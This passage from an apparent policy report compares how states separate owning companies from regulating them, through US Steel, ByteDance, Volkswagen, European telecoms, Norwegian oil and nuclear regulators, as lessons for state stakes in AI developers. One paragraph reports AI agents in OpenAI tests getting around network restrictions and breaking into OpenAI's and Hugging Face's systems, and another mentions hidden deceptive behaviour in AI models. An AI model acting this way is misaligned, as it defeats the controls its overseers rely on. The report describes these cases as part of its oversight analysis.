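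The vetoes affected a company decision within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, though it would not lay off the roughly 800 workers, and then reversed the decision. The White House said it had blocked the move "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). US Steel said only that it had found a solution and was complying with the agreement. As far as anyone has disclosed, the government got this result without formally using the veto.

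In March 2026 U. S. Steel restarted a blast furnace at Granite City and hired about 400 people to support it, which it attributes to customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2026). Trump had also put a 50 percent tariff on imported steel, so the golden share was at most one reason for the plant's recovery.

None of the listed vetoes is about safety. On 11 August 2025, an explosion at US Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two people and injured 11. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), an independent federal investigator, found that workers had been cleaning valves with pressurised water for at least three years without a written procedure, and that the valve that burst was more than 70 years old. The accident does not show that a state director is useless, because the golden share was only two months old and the government had not yet filled its board seat. But to help prevent it,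 a director would have had to ask about valve cleaning, and Trump's letter describes the director's job as overseeing the agreement and keeping the plants open.

That November, Trump exempted coke plants, including Clairton, from a 2024 air pollution rule for two years. US Steel had asked for the exemption, according to The Allegheny Front's *Trump reverses course on coke oven rule for toxic air pollution*. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry about $4 million a year, while the industry spoke of billions. The administration probably would have been as lenient without a stake in US Steel, since 68 coal power plants got similar relief from another rule.

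### China's special management shares

Chinese state bodies have taken small stakes in private media and internet companies since 2015. In 2016 the media regulator advised these bodies to ask for a stake of at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) uses corporate records to trace such holdings to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Weibo, Tencent and Kuaishou, as well as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

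The ByteDance case is the best documented. In April 2021 three state bodies, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary. The subsidiary held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. The state's holding vehicle could name one of the subsidiary's three directors, and chose Wu Shugang, who had run the regulator's division for online commentary.

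The state held 1 percent of the shares, and the other two directors could outvote its director, Wu, on some matters. But the bylaws, which the Financial Times saw, required Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor and decides what users see. Wu could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.

The arrangement has limits. *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (BusinessLIVE, 2021) reports that ByteDance negotiated for the state to invest in its Beijing unit and not in the holding company. ByteDance says the unit has no input into its global operations. The rights differ between companies, and Kuaishou has said that its state shareholder, a Beijing broadcaster, has no veto. The regulator could order content removed without owning shares, but the ByteDance stake added a place inside the company before content was published.

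### Volkswagen's state directors and the diesel fraud

Lower Saxony has about as much influence over Volkswagen as a minority shareholder can get. It owns 11.8 percent of the shares but has 20 percent of the votes, an effective blocking minority, according to Reuters' *VW promised continuity as Lower Saxony set for new leader*. It also appoints two of the 20 members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. In 2015 one of its appointees was Stephan Weil, the head of the state government.

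For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. In 2014, researchers in the United States published road measurements of emissions far above the legal limits. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and it confessed to them on 3 September 2015. Weil said the state's representatives had been "completely surprised", according to Canadian Manufacturing's *German state governor says Volkswagen should have admitted diesel deception much earlier*.

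If Weil was right, Lower Saxony had learned nothing through its two seats and its fifth of the votes. A supervisory board does not test engines and depends largely on what managers report to it. The American regulators had no seat and no shares, but they could demand data and refuse to approve new models for sale.

The state also struggled to be strict after the fraud came out. In 2016 its directors wanted to withhold their endorsement of the managers' conduct in 2015. They gave way after the chairman appealed to them, because they feared withholding it would damage the company further, according to a source quoted in the Irish Examiner's *VW’s government shareholder did not want to back top bosses*. Weil had sent a 2015 speech about the scandal to Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers before giving it. His office said he did this to avoid legal and factual errors while lawsuits were pending,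 and denied that he had softened his criticism, according to Fox Business' *German governor defends asking VW to vet speech on automaker*.

In 2018, prosecutors in Lower Saxony ordered Volkswagen to pay €1 billion, which went to the state. Ignoring tax, the payment reduced the value of the state's Volkswagen shares by about €118 million, so the state gained roughly €880 million overall.

The Volkswagen case gives reason to doubt that a few government directors will discover a fraud that engineers or managers are hiding, though it is only one company. State ownership can't explain the cheating itself, because Fiat Chrysler's American arm, which had no government directors, later pleaded guilty to a diesel emissions fraud too. Directors could find deceptive behaviour in an AI model even harder to detect, since the developer's own staff may not know about it.

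### Published and open-ended vetoes over an AI developer

A veto over an AI developer could be limited to named subjects, as Belgium's was, with a deadline for using it and a duty to give reasons. It could also cover every resolution of the board, as the veto at Anglo-Persian did. The table assumes that the published list of subjects has only one entry, the release of a model that has failed a specified safety test.

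| Dispute | Veto limited to the published subject | Open-ended veto |
|---|---|---|
| The company wants to release a model that failed the test | The state can block the release | The state can block the release, or allow it in exchange for a favour |
| The company wants to delay a model that ministers want | The state has no say | The state can reject budgets and appointments until the company gives in |
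| Ministers dislike the model's answers about the government | The state has no say | The state can apply the same pressure, with little for outsiders to see |

A shareholder with an open-ended veto can use it to win concessions as well as to block decisions. A company needs its board to approve many things each year, and a shareholder who can refuse all of them can bargain for almost anything, including how the company's model talks about the shareholder.

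Publishing the list of subjects the state can veto does not help if they are the wrong subjects. Most of the US Steel vetoes let the government stop the company from shrinking. A similar clause for an AI developer might require the government's consent to shut down a data centre or withdraw a product. Such a clause would have let a government obstruct OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety veto has to cover starting something risky and leave the company free to stop. Appointments need the same care, because if the state had to approve the person who decides how a model should behave, as it approves the editor-in-chief at ByteDance's subsidiary, it could influence the model's answers without vetoing any of them.

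The best argument for a broader veto is that nobody can list every danger in advance. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, defends the US Steel share partly on these grounds. Ordinary national security agreements set fixed rules, while a golden share lets the company argue for an exception and the government respond to new threats. That flexibility is an advantage when a technology changes every few months, but it also lets a government trade its consent for other things it wants. The article concedes that the law leaves courts little room to question such deals.

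*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. It argues that vetoes work at specific decision points and must be binding. This argument fits a limited veto over releases, though the paper says those regimes have only partly succeeded.

A government can use even a limited veto as a threat, as it did at Granite City, where a public list of formal vetoes would have shown none. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better measure, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. It also proposes that developers name the person who made each major decision and record any warning given beforehand. A developer with a state shareholder would then record informal pressure, such as a phone call from a ministry, as well as formal vetoes.

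Their paper also describes a danger that a veto over releases would not have prevented. Between May and July 2026, before any release decision, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so even a government director who read every board paper in between would probably have had nothing to veto.

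## Separating owner from regulator by law: European telecoms and Norwegian oil

In most European countries in the 1980s, a ministry or state agency ran the telephone network, sold telephones, and decided which other companies' telephones customers could connect. Telephone makers therefore rarely dealt with an outside regulator like the American ones that pressed Volkswagen about its diesel engines, which owned no part of the company.

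### How European law came to require separation

In Belgium that agency was the Régie des Télégraphes et des Téléphones (RTT). When the retail chain GB-Inno-BM began selling cheap telephones without RTT's approval, RTT went to court to make the chain tell customers that the phones were unapproved. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 1991 that a state may not let a network monopoly that sells equipment also set the standards for equipment and check competitors' products against them. RTT objected that nobody had shown it treating a rival unfairly, but the court held that this did not matter because the arrangement itself gave RTT an advantage.

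By then the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, had put the same rule into directives, which are European laws that each member state must write into its own. A directive of May 1988 required governments to hand the approval of telephones and similar equipment to a body independent of the network operators by July 1989. Another, in June 1990, extended the rule to licences and radio frequencies. France asked the court to annul the 1988 directive. In March 1991 the court struck down parts of it but kept the separation, because a seller that approves equipment can decide at will which rival products reach the network.

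France had assigned approval to a different directorate of the same ministry. In 1993 the court ruled that directorates of one administration are not independent of each other. By that standard, the US Commerce Department could not separate its shares in an AI developer from its export controls by assigning them to different offices within the department.

None of these rules required a government to sell its telephone company, because the European treaties let member states choose between public and private ownership. The Commission could only insist that someone other than the owner regulate the market. A 1997 directive dealt specifically with governments that kept their shares, and its wording remains almost unchanged in current law.

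### What the European code requires

The current law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), known as the European Electronic Communications Code. Article 6 requires states that retain ownership or control of a telecoms company to ensure "effective structural separation" between regulation and the activities of ownership. The requirement has no minimum stake. Articles 7 to 9 deal with ways a minister might get around that separation.

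| What a minister might try | What the Code provides |
|---|---|
| Telling the regulator what to decide | The regulator may neither seek nor take instructions |
| Reversing a decision | Only an appeal body may suspend or overturn it |
| Dismissing the head of the regulator | Allowed only if the head no longer meets conditions that national law set before the appointment; the head gets written reasons and can go to court |
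| Appointing a friend | Selection must be open and based on merit, for a term of at least three years |
| Cutting the money | The regulator has its own published budget, and the state must give it adequate staff and funds |

These protections have gaps. A three-year term is shorter than most parliamentary terms, so one government can choose the regulator's head twice, and a head who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please it. The Code also permits "supervision in accordance with national constitutional law", and what that allows varies by country.

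The protections are also strongest for economic regulation. Most of the tasks that the Code requires a state to give its fully protected regulator concern competition, access to networks and the treatment of customers. A state may give other tasks, such as managing radio frequencies, to a different authority. That authority must be separate from the state's work as owner, but the Code's limits on instructions and dismissal do not cover it. A country that copied the Code for AI would have to add safety testing to the regulator's list of tasks to protect it in the same way.

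An earlier version of the rule on dismissal has been tested in court. In 2013 Spain merged its telecoms regulator into a larger authority, and the regulator's president and a board member lost their posts before their terms ended. The European court ruled in 2016 that a reorganisation alone did not justify removing them early.

It is harder to say how independent the regulators became in practice. On the index used in Ugur (2009), *Is regulatory quality related to industry performance?*, telecoms regulators in the 15 countries that were EU members before 2004 averaged 0.55 out of 1 for independence in 2003, over a decade after separation became compulsory. The index combines budget, staff numbers and whether the regulator shares its powers with other public bodies, so a small regulator would score badly even if ministers never interfered, and a large one could score well while taking orders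 from them. Ugur also found little correlation between these scores and market results such as prices, which seems at odds with the telecoms studies described earlier, in which independence reduced favouritism.

### A "regulatory holiday" for Deutsche Telekom

In early 2007 the German state owned about 32 percent of Deutsche Telekom, the former monopoly, according to DW's *EU Takes on Telecom Law* (2007). The company was spending €3 billion on a faster internet network for 50 cities, ten of which already had it. Telekom wanted to keep competitors off the network while it earned back the investment. It asked for a three-year "regulatory holiday", according to Crowell & Moring's *EC Endorses German Regulatory Measure Which Will Open Markets*.

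The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had planned to make Telekom open its broadband network to competitors, including the new part. The Commission backed the plan and urged the regulator to carry it out as soon as possible. The Commission believed customers could easily switch between the new and older connections, so both belonged to the same market and the same rules should apply.

Germany's parliament then exempted "new markets" in principle from this kind of regulation, through a February 2007 amendment to the Telecommunications Act of 2004. The regulator could make an exception only if the lack of rules would hinder lasting competition, and in deciding this it had to pay particular attention to investment and innovation. The text did not mention Telekom, but critics called it the "Lex Telekom".

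The government said it wanted to encourage investment, but it also had money at stake. German taxes on company profits were then a little under 40 percent, so by the formula given earlier the state lost roughly 20 cents for every euro of profit that moved from Telekom to a German competitor.

Accounts differ on what the regulator thought of the new law. DW reports that the Commission thought the law went against the regulator's wishes, while Benton's *Telekom Must Open Its Network to Rivals* reports that the Commission criticised the regulator for endorsing the exemption. DW's account is more plausible, because the law exempted Telekom from the regulator's own new rules, as Agence Europe's *Commission continues infringement procedure against Germany on broadband Internet networks* (2007) notes.

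The Commission had tried to talk Germany out of the amendment in late 2006. On 26 February 2007, two days after it took effect, the Commission sent a formal warning and gave Germany 15 days to reply instead of the usual two months. A second warning followed in May. The Commission sued in September, according to The In-House Lawyer's *Commission victorious in ‘regulatory holiday’ action brought against Germany*, and won on 3 December 2009.

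Germany argued in case C-424/07 that it had only structured the regulator's discretion in advance, to provide legal certainty. It pointed out that the regulator still "may" regulate a new market, and that the Commission's own guidance advised against regulating new markets too early. The court agreed that regulators should be cautious with new markets. But European law gave the regulator the power to decide case by case, and a national parliament could not decide in advance for a whole class of markets.

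The court objected to the rest of the clause for similar reasons. European law lists several aims for telecoms regulators and leaves them to weigh those aims against each other, so the German parliament could not put investment first. It also could not demand evidence of long-term harm when the European test was only whether competition was effective. The Commission lost on one point, the definition of a "new market", which was harmless in itself, as Körber (2010) points out in *EuGH*, a commentary printed with the judgment.

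As in the Belgian telephone case, the court only had to establish who held the power to decide. It did not examine whether Germany had acted as a shareholder. Some people suspected that Germany had, according to Körber, but this would have been very hard to prove, since a government with no shares might have passed the same law to get faster internet.

### What the outside enforcer added

None of the protections in the table above would have saved the Bundesnetzagentur's plan. Parliament changed the law that the regulator had to apply, without any minister giving the regulator an order or dismissing its president. A regulator cannot normally overrule its own parliament, but the Commission, which owned no Telekom shares, could take the German state to court because European law ranks above German law.

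The United States has no equivalent. Congress could exempt an AI developer in which the government held shares, as it once exempted the Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam. Courts could set aside the exemption only if it violated the Constitution.

The Commission could also act against the company itself. In 2003 it fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million for charging competitors so much to use its lines that they could not match its retail prices. Telekom replied that the German regulator had approved its charges. The European courts held that the company could still have adjusted its prices, and the last appeal failed in October 2010, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the €12.6 million fine* (2010).

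Both cases were slow. The German clause remained in force for two years and nine months before the court ruled against it, nearly as long as the regulatory holiday Telekom had asked for. A first ruling of this kind also carries no fine. An AI developer would replace its models several times during a case that long, so an outside enforcer would need the power to suspend an exemption while the case was pending.

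It is also unclear how much the ruling changed for Telekom's competitors. Körber expected little practical effect, because the company was already negotiating with them over access and had reached some agreements. The regulator had also remained active, and in October 2009 it rejected charges that Telekom wanted to impose for unused fibre lines, among other things.

Körber also worried that the court, by protecting the regulator from the German government, had protected the Commission's influence over the regulator. The Commission recommends which telecoms markets need regulation, and national regulators usually treat its recommendations as binding although they are not legally binding. The criticism is fair, but the Commission, unlike the German state, would not have profited from a lenient decision.

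Telekom's argument about investment eventually entered European law. A reform that took effect in December 2009, the same month as the ruling, required regulators to consider the risk a company runs when it builds a new network, and the Code keeps that requirement. The In-House Lawyer warned that governments might use it to justify favouring their old monopolies. However, the requirement applies in every member state and leaves the judgment to the regulator, so a government trying to help its own company can't rely on it alone.

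### Norway's three bodies

Norway split responsibility for its oil industry among three bodies in 1972, about a year after production began. A ministry made policy and awarded the licences to explore and produce. Statoil, a new state-owned company, handled commercial operations. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate collected data, supervised all the oil companies, including Statoil, and gave the ministry technical advice. Development agencies later recommended this division to other oil-producing countries as the "Norwegian Model".

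The division kept Statoil from supervising itself but did not stop the state from favouring it. For years Statoil received at least half of every new licence. Doric and Dimovski (2018) note in *Managing petroleum sector performance* that it had a privileged position for about 20 years, until Norway joined the European Economic Area. The EEA extends much of EU market law to a few neighbouring countries. In Norway, too, outside law was needed to put the state's company on an equal footing with its competitors.

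The separation was also less complete than commonly believed. The ministry that directed oil policy also held the state's shares in Statoil and oversaw the Petroleum Directorate. The state moved the shares to a different ministry only in 2022, 50 years after the company, by then called Equinor, was founded. The earlier arrangement would be hard to defend under the European Code.

*Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of Statoil by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad, attributes Norway's success to much more than the three-body structure. The political system was also able to restrain Statoil at a few important moments. In 1985 the government redirected a large part of Statoil's oil income to the state, because politicians from several parties feared that the company was becoming too powerful. A few years later, huge cost overruns at Statoil's Mongstad refinery forced out its board and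 chief executive. Both were political decisions that the three-body structure alone would not have produced.

### The safety authority

The Petroleum Directorate was originally responsible both for helping Norway get as much value as possible from its oil fields and for making sure that companies worked safely, two jobs that could conflict. In January 2004 Norway moved the safety work into a new Petroleum Safety Authority, which answered to the ministry responsible for labour. In the United States, the Minerals Management Service both collected oil revenue and policed offshore safety until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

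Within a year, the new authority had to investigate the state's own company. In November 2004 gas escaped from a well under Snorre A, a Statoil platform in the North Sea, and spread beneath the installation. It did not ignite, and the crew regained control of the well. The authority reported 28 breaches of the rules and serious failures at every level of Statoil's organisation. Statoil later accepted a fine of 80 million kroner. The state owned more than 70 percent of Statoil then and therefore bore most of the cost.

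Despite one severe report, the authority was not always strict. In 2019 Norway's auditor general criticised it for using its strongest powers too late and for not checking whether companies had corrected their faults. The cases included the Goliat platform, run by the Italian company Eni, so the leniency was apparently not a favour to Statoil alone.

For AI, the Petroleum Safety Authority is a more useful precedent than the three-way division of 1972. The 1972 division separated the company from its regulator but left the regulator in the same ministry that handled the state's roles as owner and promoter. The 2004 reform put the safety inspectors under a minister who managed no shares and had no production target.

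### Ten oil-producing countries

Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, compared ten oil-producing countries with very different arrangements to see whether the Norwegian division would work elsewhere. They concluded that an oil industry can do well without it. The results depended on how capable the country's public institutions were and whether its leaders faced real political competition.

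| | Capable institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive politics** | Separation can work well, as in Norway | The hardest case: nobody can control the whole industry, but separation is difficult to carry out |
| **Unchallenged leader** | One body can often do all three jobs, though the arrangement may not survive a change of leader | Better to combine the jobs until the institutions improve |

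Political competition matters because a regulator that finds fault with the state's company needs an opposition, a press or a court to take up its findings. Without them, the ruler can settle the matter privately, even if the law separates the two bodies. An earlier draft, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, gives Nigeria as the example of political competition with weak institutions, and advises reformers there to build skills step by step.

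Ten countries are too few to separate the effects of institutions and politics from those of geology, oil prices and history. The study is also about how well the oil industry performed. The draft expressly leaves aside the effect on human welfare when an unchallenged leader runs everything through one company, which is a large omission for anyone interested in oversight.

Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, looked at a dozen cases in countries that had little administrative or technical capacity when they set up their oil institutions, and scored performance and accountability separately. In Angola, the state company Sonangol both regulated the oil industry and took part in it. It bargained hard with foreign companies, kept their costs down and brought in a large share of the revenue throughout a long civil war. But it answered to the president's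 circle and hardly at all to the public, and corruption was widespread. Combining the two roles made Angola better at producing oil but left Angolans with little idea of where the money went.

Some evidence suggests that separation helps under the right conditions. A 2016 study by Kemal, cited by Doric and Dimovski, estimated that creating a separate regulator and confining the national oil company to business raises a country's income by around 10 percent, although this may depend on political conditions. That is a surprisingly large effect for an administrative reform, and countries that adopt it may be improving in other ways at the same time. Doric and Dimovski also recommend separation after studying ten European countries. They chose countries with similar institutions and stable politics, so their result applies to the top left of the table and is only weak evidence about the rest.

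### Copying the model

Thurber and colleagues found that separation worked in countries with competitive politics and a generally capable state. A government with a stake in an American or European AI developer would start with both. But Heller and Marcel count knowledge of the particular industry as a separate kind of capacity, and a rich country can be short of it when the industry is new. Norway was short of it around 1970. Its industry ministry had almost nobody who understood oil, so in 1968 it hired Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist who became one of the designers of Norway's system.

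This shortage is harder for AI regulators to overcome, because the developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models and can pay them far more than a ministry can. A regulator that is legally separate from the company but depends on it for experts and test results would have little independence in practice. Heller and Marcel suggest that countries in this position bring in outside expertise to support the regulator until it can manage alone.

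Their other suggestion is to combine the jobs at first and separate them later, as Brazil did. Its state oil company, Petrobras, dominated the industry from 1954 and became a world leader in deep-water drilling, and Brazil created an independent petroleum agency only in 1997. Algeria tried to separate the jobs in 2005 and met wide opposition, including from executives of the state oil company, Sonatrach, who saw the reform as a rejection of what they had achieved.

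Heller and Marcel attribute the difference partly to the strength of other institutions. On the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, Brazil scored −0.15 and Algeria −0.42 at the time of their reforms. This gap seems too small to explain much. The gap in regulatory quality was wider, with Brazil at 0.41 and Algeria at −0.43. Brazil was also a democracy by then, and its voters wanted the company's monopoly to end.

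A government that intends to separate its roles as owner and regulator of an AI developer would do better to set up and staff the regulator before it takes a stake, while the company still has no allies in the ministry that will hold the shares. Petrobras had 43 years to grow before Brazil gave it a separate regulator, and an AI developer could become as hard to regulate in a small fraction of that time.

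## Safety regulators facing state-owned operators: nuclear power

Telecoms regulators mostly decide which companies may use a network and on what terms. A nuclear regulator decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run, which is much closer to deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. In both fields the evidence is technical, and competent engineers can disagree about it. The worst accidents are rare, so twenty years without one is weak evidence of safety. Governments keep some of the information secret for security reasons, and they badly want the industry to succeed.

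When a state owns a reactor, shutting it down for a safety inspection also has a visible cost to the state. A one-gigawatt reactor that sells its electricity at €50 per megawatt-hour takes in about €1.2 million a day, and the state loses that revenue for every day the reactor is shut down.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. It did not own the commercial plants it licensed, so its conflict of interest came from promoting the industry. In 1954 Congress made the spread of peaceful nuclear power a national goal, but private companies hesitated to take on the cost and risk. According to the official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, the AEC tried to win these companies over, partly by keeping its safety rules from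 becoming too burdensome.

In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, near Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert safety committee reported that there was "insufficient information" to assure the public's safety at that site. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he had accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking. The commissioners then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, one of the three, worried that waiting might delay an important programme. He said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do."

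The AEC refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only in confidence. In 1966, after the reactor had started up, part of its fuel melted, but almost no radiation escaped. A loose metal plate had blocked the coolant, so the accident doesn't prove that the committee's 1956 doubts were right.

Congress considered splitting the AEC after this dispute. Its staff advised against a split, mainly because it would be hard to recruit good people for an agency that only regulated. Instead, a 1957 law gave the safety committee a permanent legal basis and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it wanted, which insured reactor owners against the cost of a large accident.

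Orders for reactors then boomed, and between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. Manufacturers were designing plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one much larger than 200. The AEC also moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to the fast breeder, over the objections of its own regulatory staff.

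In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. They used an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It also published interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

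The Idaho model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and AEC staff believed the problem could soon be solved. They may have been right. Hearings lasting 135 days led to only small, though important, changes in the interim rules, and larger tests in the late 1970s suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the Idaho tests had indicated. But the AEC did not know this when it hid the Idaho results in 1971. At the time, utilities wanted faster licences and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor.

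The 1957 law required the AEC to publish its expert committee's reports, but the agency still withheld the results of a troubling experiment 14 years later. A law requiring an AI regulator to publish its final assessments could leave the same gap if it does not also cover the underlying test results.

### What the split changed

In 1974 Congress divided the AEC into the NRC, which regulates, and an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. President Ford signed the law on 11 October, and both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). By then both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the AEC split, according to the NRC's history page. Critics thought the AEC was too lenient, while Nixon had asked for a new agency during the oil crisis because he hoped it would license plants faster.

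The NRC's commissioners now made the final decisions on safety, and they had no reactor programme to protect. But the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work and many of its habits. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island examined the NRC as well as the plant. One serving NRC commissioner told it that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry."

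The commission found that the NRC often labelled safety problems "generic" when they affected several plants, which allowed the agency to license each plant without solving them. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector had spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in an incident at an Ohio plant where operators had mistakenly shut off emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. He reached two commissioners only a week before the accident.

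Four years of legal separation had therefore not produced a strict regulator. It took a partial meltdown for the NRC to station at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data from all of them. The separation may have made these reforms easier, since the NRC had no promotional work to defend.

### Japan: a captured regulator and a private operator

Before 2011, Japan's main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was a division of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted industry, as the International Business Times notes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was private.

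On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry whose ten members included a seismologist, two doctors, two lawyers and a local resident. They held 900 hours of hearings, according to NEI Magazine's *A manmade accident*, and concluded that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had captured its regulator.

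In its executive summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the inquiry blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". It attributed the root causes to the way the industry and its regulation were organised rather than to the incompetence of individuals.

TEPCO had known since 2006 that flooding could cut off all power at the plant. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that NISA recommended some improvements but did not require them, and never instructed the company to prepare for severe flooding. The inquiry also found that a second regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

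A government can therefore lose control of a dangerous industry without owning any of it. NISA's parent ministry wanted nuclear power to expand, and NISA relied on the operators for expertise. The US government would create much the same arrangement if it let a department that promotes AI also judge AI's safety, even if it bought no shares in any AI developer.

### Japan: a strict regulator and a state-controlled operator

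In July 2012 a public fund that METI supervises put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took just over half the votes. The state now had several reasons to want TEPCO's reactors running. It planned to recover about ¥4 trillion of clean-up costs by eventually selling its shares at a profit, and TEPCO estimated that each restarted reactor would add roughly ¥100 billion a year to its earnings.

That September Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and attached it to the environment ministry instead of METI. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The law restricts NRA staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, since an official who expects to return to METI has a reason not to offend it.

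In September 2020 an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. Intruder detectors at the plant were also faulty, and TEPCO had not put adequate substitutes in place. In March 2021 the NRA gave these failures its most serious rating, and in April it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented the company from running the reactors. The NRA lifted the ban on 27 December 2023.

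The NRA kept a state-controlled company's largest plant shut for about 32 months, even though the government wanted more nuclear power. The ban probably hurt TEPCO less than its length suggests, because the company also lacked the local consent that Japanese utilities usually seek before restarting a plant. The NRA's conduct was also imperfect, since its staff learned of the borrowed card in September 2020 but did not tell the commissioners until the following January.

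The new law deserves only part of the credit. Fukushima had turned much of the public against nuclear power, and ignoring a second TEPCO scandal would have ruined the NRA. An AI regulator set up before any disaster would have the same kind of legal powers but less public support for using them.

The plant's unit 6 restarted early in 2026. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster were back in service by June. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing to restart more during a global oil crisis.

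A second reactor, unit 7, will start more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule on a required anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that TEPCO announced the delay on 26 November after finding a construction problem.

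The NRA also has no role in approving evacuation plans, and even an independent regulator can be strict only about the subjects the law gives it. When Niigata prefecture agreed to the restart, it asked the national government for progress on seven matters. Unit 6 was already running by November 2026. At that point, work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and none of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation routes was complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

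### France: the cracked pipes of 2022

France gets most of its electricity from reactors run by Électricité de France (EDF). The state owned about 84 percent of EDF in early 2022 and has owned all of it since June 2023. A 2006 law made the safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), independent of ministers. Its five commissioners serve six-year terms that cannot be renewed. The president chooses three, and the heads of the two chambers of parliament choose one each.

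In late 2021 EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant during an inspection that French rules require every ten years. EDF shut the other reactors of the same design as a precaution, then looked for similar cracks elsewhere. By late August 2022, 32 of its 56 reactors were out of service, about a dozen because of the cracks and most of the rest for ordinary maintenance.

Nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest in more than 30 years. EDF had to buy electricity at crisis prices to supply its customers, and it estimated that the lost output reduced its operating earnings before depreciation by about €29 billion. It made a net loss of €17.9 billion that year.

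EDF decided to shut the reactors without an order from ASN, although people sometimes cite this as a case of a regulator closing half of a state company's reactors. EDF also proposed which reactors to inspect and in what order. ASN reviewed this inspection programme, judged it appropriate in July 2022, and had to be satisfied with the repairs. In March 2023, after EDF reported a crack 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick at its Penly plant, ASN asked it to revise the programme.

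EDF might have been slower to act under a weaker regulator, but it knew ASN could stop its reactors because ASN had done so before. In October 2016 ASN gave EDF three months to check suspect steel parts in five reactors, which meant shutting them down. In September 2017 it ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin until the company strengthened a canal embankment that an earthquake might have breached.

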